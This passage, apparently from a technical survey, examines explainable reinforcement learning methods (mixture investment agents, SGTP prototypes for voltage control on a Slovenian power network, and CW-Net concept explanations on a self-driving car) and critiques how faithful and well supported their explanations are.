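D's weights seem to have shifted, because the orchestrating agent's results differ from those of a plain mix, which uses the prior weights unchanged. The orchestrating agent raised D's satisfaction index from 14.5 to 19.5 and the final portfolio from 22.6 to 23.8 million kroner. For A, the index rose only from 3.0 to 3.1 and the portfolio stayed at 20.9 million. D's profile explains the direction of the shift. Combined with the experts' coefficients, it gives a liking of about 0.49 for stocks, 0.16 for savings, and less than zero for everything else, so the reward favours the agents that buy stocks. The extra return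 came with more risk. Maree reports that D's Sharpe ratio, the average monthly return divided by its variability, was 0.34 with the orchestrating agent and 0.37 with the plain mix.

A high score on the satisfaction index means that the portfolio agrees with the expert panel, because the index uses the same expert coefficients as the trait agents' priors. It is weak evidence that customers would be satisfied. Maree and Omlin cite a finding that people are happier when their spending suits their personality, and hypothesise that the same holds for investments, but no customer rated a portfolio or tried to use an explanation. Maree reports that the bank received the system well, and imagines an online dashboard where customers could view and correct their personality profiles.

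### Different weights, same investment

In the months when the openness and extraversion agents both buy only stocks, A's investment depends only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 0.22 and 0.14 have the same effect as 0.36 and 0, or 0 and 0.36. If the adviser attributes 22% of such a month's plan to openness, the plan equally supports any other share from 0 to 36%.

Earlier months can help if the weights stay constant. Only the openness agent buys luxury items, so A's early spending on them shows how much weight that agent has. If the weights can change every month, the early spending no longer determines the later split.

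This problem can also arise when no two behaviours are identical. The delivery robot's speed of 0.47 metres per second came from weights of 0.3 on heading for the goal, 0.6 on giving way and 0.1 on passing through a doorway. Weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.9 on the same behaviours give the same speed, since 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. The first set of weights implies that the robot slowed mainly for a person, and the second that it slowed mainly for a doorway.

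The general condition is a linear dependence among the behaviours' actions. Suppose there are numbers c₁, c₂, …, not all zero, such that

Σₖ cₖ · aₖ = 0 and Σₖ cₖ = 0

Adding a multiple of the numbers c to the weights changes neither the action nor the sum of the weights. The multiple only has to be small enough that no weight falls below zero. For the investment agents in the later months, c is +1 for openness, −1 for extraversion and 0 for the rest.

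An action made of d independent numbers can therefore determine at most d + 1 weights. The robot's speed is one number, so it can determine at most two weights, too few for the robot's three behaviours. A division of money among five investments has four independent numbers, since the fifth share is whatever remains, so it can determine all five agents' weights, but only when the agents' proposals are linearly independent.

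Statisticians call this problem identifiability, meaning whether data can determine a model's parameters. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) gives conditions under which data determine a mixture's components and weights, except for how the components are labelled. Even then, the data cannot determine which component should be called "openness". Some of the guarantees in *Improving Minimax Estimation Rates for Contaminated Mixture of Multinomial Logistic Experts* (2026) require a linear-independence condition. Experts built from ReLU, a very common function in neural networks, violate that condition.

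The orchestrating agent computes definite weights, so something in training must have selected them. Where the reward depends only on a sum of weights, the penalty determines how that sum is split. If the reward raised D's combined weight on openness and extraversion from 0.50 to 0.60, the penalty would be smallest with each weight rising by 0.05, to 0.28 and 0.32. The split would then mostly repeat the personality profile that went into the system.

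Without a prior, the final weights can depend on the starting weights. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a mixture of fixed policies whose weights follow the gradient of the reward. Policies that earn less than the best lose their weight over time. Among policies that tie for best, the one with the larger starting weight keeps increasing its lead, because each policy's score grows in proportion to its current weight. If two equally good policies start at 0.3 and 0.2, the first one's score initially grows 1.5 times as fast. A large final weight may therefore reflect only a larger starting weight. The final weights can still matter, because policies that earn the same reward in training may behave differently in new conditions.

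The simplest remedy is to add up the weights of behaviours that currently agree, and tell customer A that 36% of the plan comes from agents that buy only stocks. Designers can also choose behaviours that prescribe clearly different actions, and check for linear dependence in each situation where they want to show weights. A stronger remedy is to let only one behaviour act at a time. *SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) uses a readable router that picks one simple controller at each step. *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* (Wabartha and Pineau, 2024) likewise builds a policy from a limited number of linear sub-policies, one of which acts at any moment. A reader can then inspect the active controller without dividing credit among several. If two controllers are identical, the choice of which one to name is still arbitrary.

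In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Greater Transparency*, Schier, Schubert and Rosenhahn use dynamic mixture policies, which divide the agent's observation into parts and give each part its own policy. For a car, one part might describe a nearby vehicle and another the road ahead. Naming a policy after its input has a firmer basis than naming it after a personality trait, because a policy that receives only data about the nearby vehicle cannot base its proposal on the road. They report that their mixtures perform competitively with standard policies and sometimes better, including in driving tasks. But if the vehicle and road policies both call for the same braking, the braking alone doesn't show how to divide the credit between them.

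### What changes from month to month

The four real customers' weights stayed constant for the whole 28 years. Their investments shifted broadly from mortgage repayments to stocks and then to savings, so all of that change came from inside the five trait agents. The weights help to explain why A's plan differs from D's, but not why A's plan changes over time.

Maree also gives an example in which the weights change over time. The bank had only six years of transactions per customer, so he created an artificial Customer E by copying data from two real ones. E spends conscientiously for ten years, then mostly like an extravert for ten, and then conscientiously again. Maree trained orchestrating agents for 500 real customers and used the results to train a recurrent network that predicts the weights from the latest six years of spending. For E, the network first put most of the weight on the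 conscientiousness agent, shifted over a few years to a mixture in which the extraversion agent had the largest weight, and later shifted back. The investments went from property to stocks and savings, and finally to mortgage repayments.

A six-year window would smooth the transitions in any case. More importantly, E's weights depend on E's spending, not on share prices or the state of the portfolio. They show how the adviser's assessment of the customer changes, whereas the delivery robot's weights showed how it responded to its current situation.

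To explain the inner workings of the trait agents, Maree and Omlin fitted a surrogate to each one. They reduced each state to two market indicators and the portfolio's age. The first indicator, which signals whether an asset looks oversold or overbought, had three levels, and the second, which signals whether to buy or sell, had two. Age had 28 levels, one for each year. This gives 3 × 2 × 28 = 168 possible states, of which 102 occurred. They also sorted the investment shares into five levels.

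The surrogate is a Markov model with two tables of probabilities, one for moving from each state to each other state and one for taking each action in each state. Given only the first state, the model generates a full sequence of investments. The arrows in its diagram are labelled with probabilities, like those in the abstract policy graphs in the first section, whereas observations trigger the transitions in state machines extracted from recurrent networks.

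Maree and Omlin describe the fidelity as high, but they support this only with plots that compare the agents' investments with the surrogates' over the same price history used to fit the surrogates. The period has 336 months, so each of the 102 states covers only about three months on average, and no state can recur in a later year because each state includes the portfolio's age. A surrogate could therefore pass this test just by storing what the agent did in each year.

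Maree and Omlin varied the number and size of the levels and found that the portfolio's age carried the most information about the agents' actions, more than the market indicators did. They see this as a reason for confidence, since a strategy that depends little on market signals should also work in unfamiliar markets. But the agents may instead have learned which investments did well in which years. In the data, age runs from 0 in January 1994 to 1 in December 2021, so each age corresponds to exactly one date, and an agent that had learned the history would look the same as one that had learned to be cautious with an old portfolio. Running the agents on portfolios that start in different years, or on other price histories, would distinguish these explanations.

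## Patterns over time: voltage control in a power network

PW-Net compares the current moment with other single moments, which often gives too little information. Suppose the voltage at the far end of a village power line is 4% above its nominal value. At 10 a.m. on a sunny day, it is still rising, and someone may soon have to act. At 4 p.m., the same reading is falling, and the problem will resolve itself. If all the other readings also match, the two moments get identical similarity scores, so an explanation based on those scores can't distinguish them. The investment adviser's constant weights didn't help explain timing either.

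*Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning* (Dobravec and Žabkar, 2026) instead uses stretches of behaviour as prototypes. Its wrapper, SGTP, compares the last 24 hours on a power network with a few typical days. An explanation might be that the recent hours match a day with a midday peak in solar power, so the controller calls mainly on customers at the end of the line.

### Seven customers on one network

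The test case is a simulation of a real low-voltage network, the part of the grid that supplies homes. Elektro Gorenjska, the company where Dobravec works, operates the network in Slovenia. Seven customers have solar panels and batteries that the agent can control. An earlier paper by Dobravec and Žabkar (2025), *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy in Distribution Network Control*, appears to use the same network. The network in that paper has 26 customers, and its solar panels produce more electricity over a year than the customers use, so the usual problem is voltage that is too high.

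The state lists the voltage at each connection point as a fraction of the nominal value. The agent has to keep these voltages between 0.95 and 1.05. A day has 96 steps of 15 minutes, and at each step the agent sends each of the seven customers a number from −1 to 1. Negative numbers lower consumption or increase the power sent into the grid, and positive numbers limit generation. The reward balances voltage quality against the amount of intervention and the energy lost in the lines.

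### From recorded days to commands

SGTP starts from a black-box policy that already controls the network, and proceeds in six steps:

1. Run the policy on two years of measurements. At every step, record its action and the list of numbers that its encoder computes from the voltages.
2. Cut the record into overlapping windows of L steps. For the network L is 96, a full day. For Car Racing it is 100, enough for a bend or a straight.
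3. Sort the windows into clusters with k-means. Dobravec and Žabkar settled on three clusters for the network and two for Car Racing.
4. In each cluster, take the real window nearest the centre as the prototype.
5. While the controller runs, a learned encoder condenses the last L steps into a short list of numbers, and does the same for each prototype. PW-Net's formula turns the distances between these lists into similarity scores.
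6. Compute the commands as y(t) = W · a(t), where a(t) holds the K similarity scores and W is a table of weights with one column per prototype.

The wrapper learns by copying the black-box policy's action at the last step of each window.

Although a prototype lasts a whole day, its column in W is a single set of seven numbers. Resemblance to the typical sunny day therefore shifts the seven commands in the same direction at eight in the morning as at one in the afternoon, and only the size of the shift changes. The controller does not look up what the agent did at a particular hour of that day. In this respect an SGTP prototype is closer to PW-Net's snapshots, each with its fixed action, than to the investment agents, which changed their proposals over time.

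The windows also don't always contain a full 24 hours of data, because each simulated episode lasts one day and the program fills the missing early part of a window with padding. If the episode starts at midnight, about two-thirds of the window is padding at 8 a.m. The amount of padding depends on the hour, so the encoder could use it to infer the time of day.

### A memory that the original policy lacks

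The black-box policy computes its action from the current state alone, so the same voltages produce the same commands at ten in the morning and at four in the afternoon. An explanation that refers to earlier hours therefore cannot describe how the original policy chose its action, though it can be true of the wrapper, which receives the history. SGTP's explanations make most sense if the wrapper replaces the original policy in controlling the network.

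Training doesn't force the wrapper to use the history either. The action it has to copy depends only on the last entry in the window, so its encoder could ignore the other 95 entries without losing accuracy. To measure how much those entries matter, one could replace them with entries from a different day and check whether the commands change.

Memory could help a controller here, because the state contains voltages but no battery levels, and a battery that has been charging all morning may have little room left. A policy trained on windows from the start could learn to allow for that, but SGTP copies a policy that never had the information.

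Prototypes can be part of an agent from the start. *This State Looks Like That* presents ProtoSAC, which learns its prototypes along with the task and mixes their action distributions according to how similar the current state is to each prototype. It matched the standard version of the same learning algorithm on eight control tasks. ProtoSAC has no separate original policy for the explanation to misdescribe, but its prototypes stand for groups of single states, so it does not solve the timing problem.

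### How close the copy comes

Dobravec and Žabkar ran each policy for 20 episodes.

| Policy | Average reward | Standard deviation | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box policy | 221.8 | 12.6 | 201.0 |
| PW-Net | 220.7 | 17.9 | 185.8 |
| SGTP | 211.5 | 14.6 | 168.4 |

SGTP's average is about 5% below the black-box policy's, and its worst episode is 16% below the black-box policy's worst. The worst-case gap matters more to someone who has to keep a network within limits.

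It is doubtful that these numbers come from the power network. The table is captioned as voltage control, but its first two averages are almost the same as the 219.6 and 220.7 that Vamshi and Yang give for Car Racing. In their 2025 paper, Dobravec and Žabkar give the same three averages as the table without naming the task. The numbers may be Car Racing scores under the wrong caption, and until that is cleared up they are weak evidence about the network.

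The action errors are clearer for Car Racing. Over a window of 100 steps with three controls, the squared differences from the original actions add up to 2.418. That is an average of 0.00806 per control per step, and its square root is about 0.09, or 4.5% of the steering range and 9% of the range of each pedal. This average doesn't show how the errors are spread across the steps. Braking fully instead of accelerating fully adds 2 to the total in a single step, so the same total could come from a wrapper that made this mistake once and copied almost every other step perfectly.

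Errors tend to be more common where the action changes. *ProtoX*, the 2022 paper on an explainer that compares game states with learned prototypes, reports accuracy separately for "flip points", the steps at which the agent switches to a new action. In Pong, the explainer predicted 95% of all actions but 84% of those at flip points. In the submarine game Seaquest, the figures were 96% and 87%. The drop was smaller in one of two Super Mario levels and absent in the other.

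For the power network, the 2025 paper reports a mean squared error of 3.218 at the last step of each window. If this figure sums the errors of seven commands, a typical command is off by 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1, which would be a poor copy. If it also sums over 96 steps, as the Car Racing figure does over 100, the typical error is 0.07. The 2026 article gives no number and describes the loss as modest.

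### Three similarities for seven commands

The formula y(t) = W · a(t) limits what the controller can do. Written out for three prototypes, it is

y(t) = a₁(t) · w₁ + a₂(t) · w₂ + a₃(t) · w₃

where each w is a fixed column of seven numbers. Whatever happens on the network, the seven commands are a mixture of the same three columns. They can vary in at most three independent directions, and at least four fixed linear equations tie them together at every moment.

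For example, if there are three customers and two prototypes, with columns (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), the third customer's command is always the average of the other two. If a cloud covers only the third customer's roof, the controller cannot change that customer's command without also changing at least one of the others. Passing each command through tanh to keep it in range makes the relationship nonlinear, but two similarity scores still determine all three commands.

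The similarity scores are also always positive. A customer with three positive weights in W can therefore never receive a negative command.

The 2025 paper states that K = 3 for the network, so the limit applies in full. The 2026 article also has three clusters but allows "one or a few" example windows for each, which could raise K somewhat. Controlling all seven customers independently would take at least seven prototypes.

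Three directions may still be enough, because all seven roofs get the same sun and voltages along a line tend to rise and fall together. A principal component analysis of the black-box policy's recorded commands could test this by measuring how much of their variation lies in the three most important directions, but neither paper reports one.

In Car Racing, the limit produces a stranger result. The wrapper has to compute steering, acceleration and braking from two prototypes, a left turn and driving forward. Neither is a right turn, presumably because the car drives around a loop in one direction. To steer right, the wrapper has to combine the two scores. With steering weights of −1 for "left turn" and +0.2 for "driving forward", scores of 0.1 and 2 give −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, a moderate right turn. The explanation would then name "driving forward" as the main reason for turning.

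### Names that come after the clustering

On the network, k-means found three groups of windows without predefined categories. The network's operators recognised them as periods of low load with voltages near nominal, ordinary daytime operation, and sunny periods with high voltages, especially at the ends of lines. Experts at Elektro Gorenjska also confirmed that the explanations matched their intuition.

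That agreement results partly from how the researchers chose the number of clusters. They looked for a clear drop in the distances within clusters and for groups that stayed stable when k-means started from different random points. They also looked for summaries that people could interpret, so they would have rejected a division that made no sense to people.

The clusters are also poorly separated. The 2025 paper measures their separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when windows lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next. By a common rule of thumb, a score must exceed 0.25 to indicate even weak structure. The score was 0.118 with three clusters and 0.131 with two. Data with many dimensions tends to score low, so the patterns may still be real, but many days must lie near a boundary, where the choice of name is close to arbitrary. K-means may also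 group windows by where they start instead of by what happened in them, because neighbouring windows overlap and are nearly copies of each other, shifted by one step.

ProtoX also leaves the naming until after training. Its encoder first learns visual similarity from sets of four game states. Training pulls a state towards one that is close in time and leads to the same action, and pushes it away from one that is close in time but leads to a different action. It also pushes this different-action state away from a fourth state much further away in time. This groups scenes that look alike, but Mario has to jump over both pipes and holes, which look different. So ProtoX adds a linear layer A, which it trains while learning to imitate the agent, with a penalty on ‖AᵀA − I‖². If the penalty were zero, the layer would preserve every distance. Because small departures are allowed, the layer can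 move pipes closer to holes without undoing the other groupings.

The finished explainer has between 12 and 42 prototypes, depending on the game, and predicts 93% to 96% of the agent's actions. To work out what a prototype means, the researchers overlay the 60 states most similar to it and look for what they share. Some prototypes in Seaquest show the submarine firing at nothing, because the agent shoots at enemies before they enter the screen. To understand these prototypes, the viewer needs to see what happens after the shot, which a longer window into the past, as in SGTP, would not show.

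*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) explains an action by identifying the behaviour it belongs to. The method converts recorded states and actions into a small set of codes, links codes that often follow one another or lie close together, and cuts the resulting graph into clusters. Each cluster is a behaviour, for which the researchers train a separate policy by behavioural cloning. To explain an action, the method finds the cloned policy whose prediction is closest to it. In four test environments, the method did better than explanations based on whole trajectories on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence.

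The names in the paper's first version vary in usefulness. The ten behaviours in Seaquest include "filling oxygen" and "moving left", but three others are all called "exploration variety", and "agent killed" is an outcome that the agent presumably did not choose. The researchers attribute the many exploration clusters to the data, which came from half-trained agents. They also tuned the balance between the two kinds of link to make the clusters interpretable, but still found one in a grid world hard to verify by eye. Even with good names, the clones for "moving right" and for one kind of exploration may both predict a move to the right. Choosing between them is then as arbitrary as choosing between two investment agents that both buy stocks.

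People can instead define a behaviour first and then measure it. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour as any function m that assigns a number to a policy, with larger numbers for policies that exhibit the behaviour more strongly. They note that Rishav and colleagues' method doesn't let users choose which behaviour to ask about. On the power network, an operator could collect recorded states with a voltage above 1.04 and define m as the average command the policy would send to the customers at the end of the line. If m is close to zero, the policy does not hold back generation there, even if the operator expected it to. K-means with three clusters, by contrast, always returns three groups to name.

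A predefined measure can detect only patterns that somebody thought to look for, and clustering can suggest others, so the two approaches complement each other. An operator could define a measure for a pattern that clustering suggested and test it on new days. Rachum and colleagues supply the definition and discuss how to adapt three existing explanation methods to it, but they do not implement any of these adaptations.

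### Rare and dangerous events

SGTP selects what is typical, so a rare event will almost never become a prototype. Suppose a fault disturbs the network for two hours once in two years. With one window per quarter-hour, a two-year record has about 70,000 windows, and at most 96 of them contain the fault. These 96 hardly move the centre of any cluster, and the window nearest the centre will come from an ordinary day. Dobravec and Žabkar acknowledge this limit and say that rare but safety-critical events may need extra safeguards or prototypes of their own.

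The explanation has no name for the fault, and the formula can also make the controller respond badly to it. If the encoder places the fault far from all three prototypes, the controller does almost nothing, like the racing car in an unfamiliar scene, even though the network may need it most then. If the encoder places the fault close to a prototype, the controller reacts as it would under ordinary conditions, and the explanation wrongly suggests that nothing unusual is happening. Dobravec and Žabkar recommend fixed limits on the commands, rules that can override them, and human approval when a situation is new or similarity is low. Those precautions help in the first case, but a similarity threshold would not detect the second.

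Another way to choose examples is by how much is at stake. Rachum and colleagues describe HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 method that summarises an agent by picking states in which different actions lead to very different outcomes, according to the agent's own estimates. A two-hour fault could rank high even if it is rare, provided that it is in the record and the agent has learned how much its actions affect the outcome. Operators could then add the fault day by hand as a fourth prototype, which would also give the controller a fourth direction in which to move the seven commands.

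## Named driving situations on a real self-driving car

People choose the concepts for the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) before training, whereas on the power network they named patterns that an algorithm had already found. The concepts are driving situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". CW-Net learns to assign each one a probability, and the car's planned movements depend on these probabilities. If the car brakes on an empty road, a display might show a high probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", so the driver would know that the software is reacting to a vehicle that isn't there.

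*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its tests on a real car. The researchers work at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, and two of them had earlier built PW-Net, the wrapper for the racing-car agent. A later version appeared in *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

### How the planner chooses

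The planner is the part of a self-driving car that decides where the car should be over the next few seconds. CW-Net wraps a modified version of a planner called DriveIRL, which Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. In its original form, DriveIRL works in four steps:

1. A hand-written generator proposes trajectories along the planned route, usually between 50 and 150 of them. They differ mainly in acceleration, from hard braking at −5 metres per second squared to a moderate +1.5.
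2. A safety filter removes trajectories that could end in a collision.
3. A neural network encodes each remaining trajectory. It starts from measurements such as the time to a possible collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the jerkiness of the ride.
4. The last layer turns each encoding into a score, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest one.

The planner learns its scores by inverse reinforcement learning, which works out from an expert's behaviour what reward the expert seems to be pursuing. Here the expert was a skilled human driver, recorded for about 556 hours. If r(τ) is the score of trajectory τ, the model gives that trajectory the probability

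P(τ) = exp r(τ) / Σ exp r(τ′)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. With scores of 2 for braking, 1 for keeping speed and −1 for accelerating, the probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Training adjusts the network so that the trajectory closest to what the human did gets a high probability.

Because the planner picks one complete trajectory, it can't average two opposite swerves into a collision.

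### A scoring layer that sees only concepts

CW-Net keeps the generator and the encoder, and replaces the last layer with two new parts. A concept classifier turns each encoding into a list of probabilities, one per concept. A new scoring layer then computes the trajectory's score from that list and receives nothing else:

encoding z(τ) → concept probabilities c(τ) → score r(τ)

The first eight concepts have the same names as the tags Phan-Minh and colleagues used to sort their recordings. The tags cover driving straight, turning right, turning left, being stopped, driving slowly, being at an intersection, being close to another road user, and approaching a stopped vehicle.

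Training aims to make CW-Net's classifier predict the right concepts and the complete wrapper make the same driving decisions as the original planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. The labels let people check whether the classifier recognised a stopped vehicle when there was one. This is an important difference from PW-Net, which had no independent record of what should count as "similar to a right turn".

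Kenny and his co-authors call the explanations causally faithful because the only path from the encoding to the score runs through CW-Net's concept probabilities. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), one of the two senior researchers contrasts this with explanations in ordinary language, which may be easy to understand but inaccurate. A language model could describe a stop convincingly without having played any part in causing it.

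Suppose, for example, that the scoring layer is a weighted sum in which "approaching stopped vehicle" has a weight of −3. If its probability is 0.9 for the trajectory that keeps speed and 0.4 for the one that brakes, it contributes −2.7 to the first score and −1.2 to the second. With all other concepts equal, the car brakes. An engineer can set the concept's probability to zero for both trajectories and recompute the scores. If the planner no longer prefers braking, the concept caused the preference.

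The guarantee is narrower than it may seem from the display, because the probabilities alone show which concepts the planner could have used, not which ones affected its choice. Suppose "driving straight" has a probability of 0.95 for every candidate. In a weighted sum, it adds the same amount to every score, so it has no influence on the choice even though it may be the largest number on the screen. To find out which concept mattered, the engineer needs the weights or an experiment like the one above.

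The example also depends on the probabilities differing between trajectories, since the scoring layer gives identical inputs identical scores. Some concepts' probabilities should differ, because a car gets closer to a stopped vehicle if it keeps its speed than if it brakes. But whether the car is at an intersection doesn't depend on how hard it is about to brake. If the scoring layer uses tiny differences in the intersection probability, that probability carries information not described by the concept's name.

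When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed the time to collision from DriveIRL's inputs, the collision rate in their replayed scenarios rose from 0.001 to 0.055, so a planner evidently needs such quantities. In CW-Net, these quantities can affect the score only through concepts like "close to another vehicle", so the concepts have to convey a good deal of information.

Even so, driving performance with the wrapper stayed within 1% of the original planner's, a small difference for a layer that forces every decision through a short list of named situations. This figure is an average, so the wrapper may still differ from the original planner on a particular stop, which matters if engineers use CW-Net to diagnose the original planner.

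### Three stops on a private track

The researchers ran the system in a Motional robotaxi on a private test track, with a safety driver ready to take over. The display showed the concepts in real time alongside the planned trajectory. The preprint's case rests mainly on three episodes from these drives.

In the first situation, the car stopped beside parked vehicles. The driver misunderstood why, and the concepts on the display helped correct the mistake. This situation is the weakest of the three as evidence for causal faithfulness, because the concepts came from a classifier that ran in parallel with the planner, and their probabilities didn't feed into the decision to stop. Kenny and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and in their supplementary material.

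A parallel classifier can still be informative, because if it recognises nearby vehicles from the planner's encoding, the encoding contains that information. But the classifier's output would be the same whether the planner's scoring layer used the information or ignored it. The explanation for the stop beside the parked vehicles is therefore the kind that Rudin warns about, since it comes from a classifier that didn't make the decision. The explanation may well have been correct, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

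In the second episode, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. Nothing else was in the way, so the driver reasonably assumed that the cone was the cause. The display instead indicated "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was no such vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped.

Removing the cone refuted the driver's theory, because the car still stopped without it. This did not directly test the rival theory that the planner had reacted to an imaginary vehicle. The evidence for that theory is the display and the fact that the scoring layer received only the concepts as input. Setting the vehicle concept's probability to zero on the recorded data would test it directly, and CW-Net's design makes this easy to do.

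Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the experimental planner's past training data. But the encoder may have represented the road correctly and the added classifier misclassified it. The two faults have the same effect within CW-Net, because the scoring layer relies on the classifier's output either way, but they need different repairs. Driving the car past the same spot with the original planner would help distinguish them. If the car also stopped, the fault probably predates the wrapper.

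In the third episode, the car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the driver took this as a sign that it had detected the cyclist and was behaving sensibly. But the probability of "close to cyclist" was low. The driver was more careful around the cyclist from then on.

Later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to receive information about cyclists. It had chosen trajectories that would have led to a collision, and each time a separate, rule-based safety system had braked at the last moment. (The published description of DriveIRL lists cyclists among the planner's inputs, so the omission belonged to this version and not to the general approach.)

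The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* gives the more careful account of this episode: CW-Net's display gave the driver a reason for caution, and the investigation found the cause afterwards. MIT News instead says the explanations revealed that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, but a low probability can't show that. The planner might have had no cyclist input, or it might have received the input and misjudged the distance. The classifier might also have failed to recognise a cyclist whom the planner had taken into account in some other way. The display was still valuable because the car, judged by its outward behaviour, had passed every test and might not otherwise have been investigated.

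### Did the concept drive the decision, and was it true?

The cone and the cyclist show why these have to be separate questions. "Approaching stopped vehicle" was false, since the road was empty, but as far as anyone can tell it was what made the planner stop, so the explanation was faithful. It was also useful because it was false. The driver could compare the display with the empty road and conclude that the planner had made a mistake, which an accurate description of the road would have hidden.

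The low probability for "close to cyclist" also failed to match the situation on the road but accurately reflected what the planner was considering. The planner had no information about cyclists, so it couldn't take one into account, and its chosen trajectory led straight towards one.

Conversely, a classifier could correctly report "close to cyclist" while the scoring layer gives that concept a weight of almost zero. The display would be accurate and reassuring, but the planner would behave as if the cyclist did not exist. The kind of causal faithfulness this architecture provides doesn't rule this out, because a concept can lie on the path to the decision without changing it.

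The preprint's concept classifier had an accuracy of only 54%. It found 77% of the real cases (recall), but only 23% of its alarms were correct (precision).

If the three figures all come from one pooled set of yes-or-no judgements, they imply that the concept was present, making "yes" the correct answer, in about 16% of them. 1,000 judgements would then divide up as follows.

| | Concept applies | Concept does not apply |
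|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 126 | 422 |
| Not flagged | 38 | 414 |

A classifier that never flagged anything would be right 84% of the time on these data, and useless. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide here. The more telling comparison is what a reader learns from the display. Before looking, the chance that a given concept applies is 16%. After an alarm it is 23%, and without one it is about 8%. Both changes go in the right direction, but neither comes close to settling what is on the road. (If the preprint's figures are averages over separate concepts, the numbers in the table would change, though the precision would remain low.)

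High precision is hard to reach for rare situations. In the DriveIRL recordings, 6.2% of the scenarios were tagged "close". If a classifier found 77% of those and raised a false alarm in 20% of the others, about four out of five of its alarms would be false. A driving display has to cover rare situations because they include many of the dangerous ones.

MIT News writes that the large labelled dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, which is a stronger claim than the preprint's numbers support. The Rundown notes that the supplementary results of the *Nature* version also contain classification errors. These errors make it harder to use the display as the cone episode suggests, by treating a disagreement between the display and the road as a warning that the planner is about to make a mistake. With a precision of 23%, disagreements are routine and most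 of them presumably have no effect on the driving, so the driver would need to know which ones do.

The planner's driving is nearly unchanged even though it depends entirely on concepts that are often misclassified. This is probably because the scoring layer learns which patterns of probabilities go with which human-like choices, so a probability that is consistently too high is as useful as a correct one. A person reading the display has only the concept names, so wrong names can mislead them.

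### Types without examples

PW-Net explained a turn by showing a picture of another turn. CW-Net instead names a type of situation, such as "close to cyclist", without a picture. This suits a moving car because a driver can read the name at a glance but has no time to compare two traffic scenes. One type can also cover thousands of scenes that look quite different. Using types made the measurements above possible, because whether a stopped vehicle is ahead is a matter of fact.

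The driver loses a way to see what the label means in practice. The driver has to guess whether, in the training labels, "close" begins at two metres or at ten, and whether a delivery van with its hazard lights on counts as a stopped vehicle. A prototype would show at least one case that the system treats as typical.

In the cone episode, the display named the vehicle that the planner was reacting to but could not show why a stretch of empty track resembled a stopped vehicle. If the phantom vehicle came from the training data, the most similar recorded scenes might have shown the reason, perhaps a shadow on the road or a bend where cars often queue. A system could show the type on the driver's display and also store the nearest examples for an engineer to examine after the stop.

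### The rest of the car

Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. This is true of the planner's choices, but the planner is only one part of the driving system. His own account of the cyclist contradicts the claim, because the backup system braked in that case.

Perception turns camera and other sensor data into a list of objects, and the planner receives part of that list. The planner's generator proposes trajectories, and the concepts explain only how the planner ranks them, not why a better trajectory was never proposed. Kenny and his co-authors left out a fourth event from the track, which came from a fault in the trajectory generator. For that event, a concept display could at best have explained why the planner preferred one bad proposal to another.

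To run CW-Net on the car, the team used Lab2Car, a program that converts a planner's rough trajectory into one that the car can follow safely (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024). Lab2Car sets limits around the rough trajectory, such as the edges of the drivable road and the furthest point the car may reach before it gets too near another vehicle. An optimiser then looks for a comfortable trajectory that stays within these limits and as close as possible to the rough one.

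The resulting drive can differ greatly from the planner's sketch. Heim and colleagues tested Lab2Car with Urban Driver, a planner that imitates human driving, in 1,602 simulated scenarios. When the car only followed the sketch, it had 0.057 front collisions per scenario and covered 215 metres on average. With added limits for obstacles and other road users, it had 0.008 and covered 136 metres. Much of the braking with those limits must therefore have come from Lab2Car.

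The same thing happened on a private track. With the limits for other vehicles switched off, the safety driver had to take over twice because the planner failed to stop for the car ahead. With the limits on, the car stopped safely behind it. An observer would have seen an ordinary, well-judged stop and could not have known that the planner had planned to keep going. The cyclist episode was similar, but it involved a different planner, and the system that braked for the cyclist may not have been Lab2Car.

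A concept display can therefore mislead the driver about the car even when it accurately reflects the planner. If the display had happened to show a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle" when the car stopped for the cyclist, the driver would naturally have assumed, wrongly, that the two were connected. This is fairly simple to fix, since the car's computers hold both the planned trajectory and the one the car follows. The driver would have learned more about the stop for the cyclist from a message such as "backup braking", shown whenever the two trajectories diverge, than from the low concept probability.

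The planner in these tests was also not Motional's best, and Tomov calls it an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. *TreeIRL* (2025) presents a newer Motional planner that adds a search through possible future actions, and gives examples of collisions by DriveIRL that the newer planner avoids. Tests on an obviously flawed planner can show that explanations expose flaws, but they don't show how much a display would help with a planner that seldom makes a visible mistake. A search would also add a stage that concept scores alone do not explain.

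### What people understood and predicted

Three episodes with a safety driver can show that an explanation is able to change someone's mind. The researchers ran online studies to find out whether explanations do so reliably.

The preprint reports a study that measured how strongly 120 people agreed with the driver's mistaken belief about the car. Mean agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them, a large difference in the right direction. But the result shows mainly that people accept the explanation they are given. If the display had named a wrong cause, agreement might have fallen just as far. A third group given plausible but false concepts would have tested whether people can tell correct explanations from false ones, which matters for a classifier with so many false alarms.

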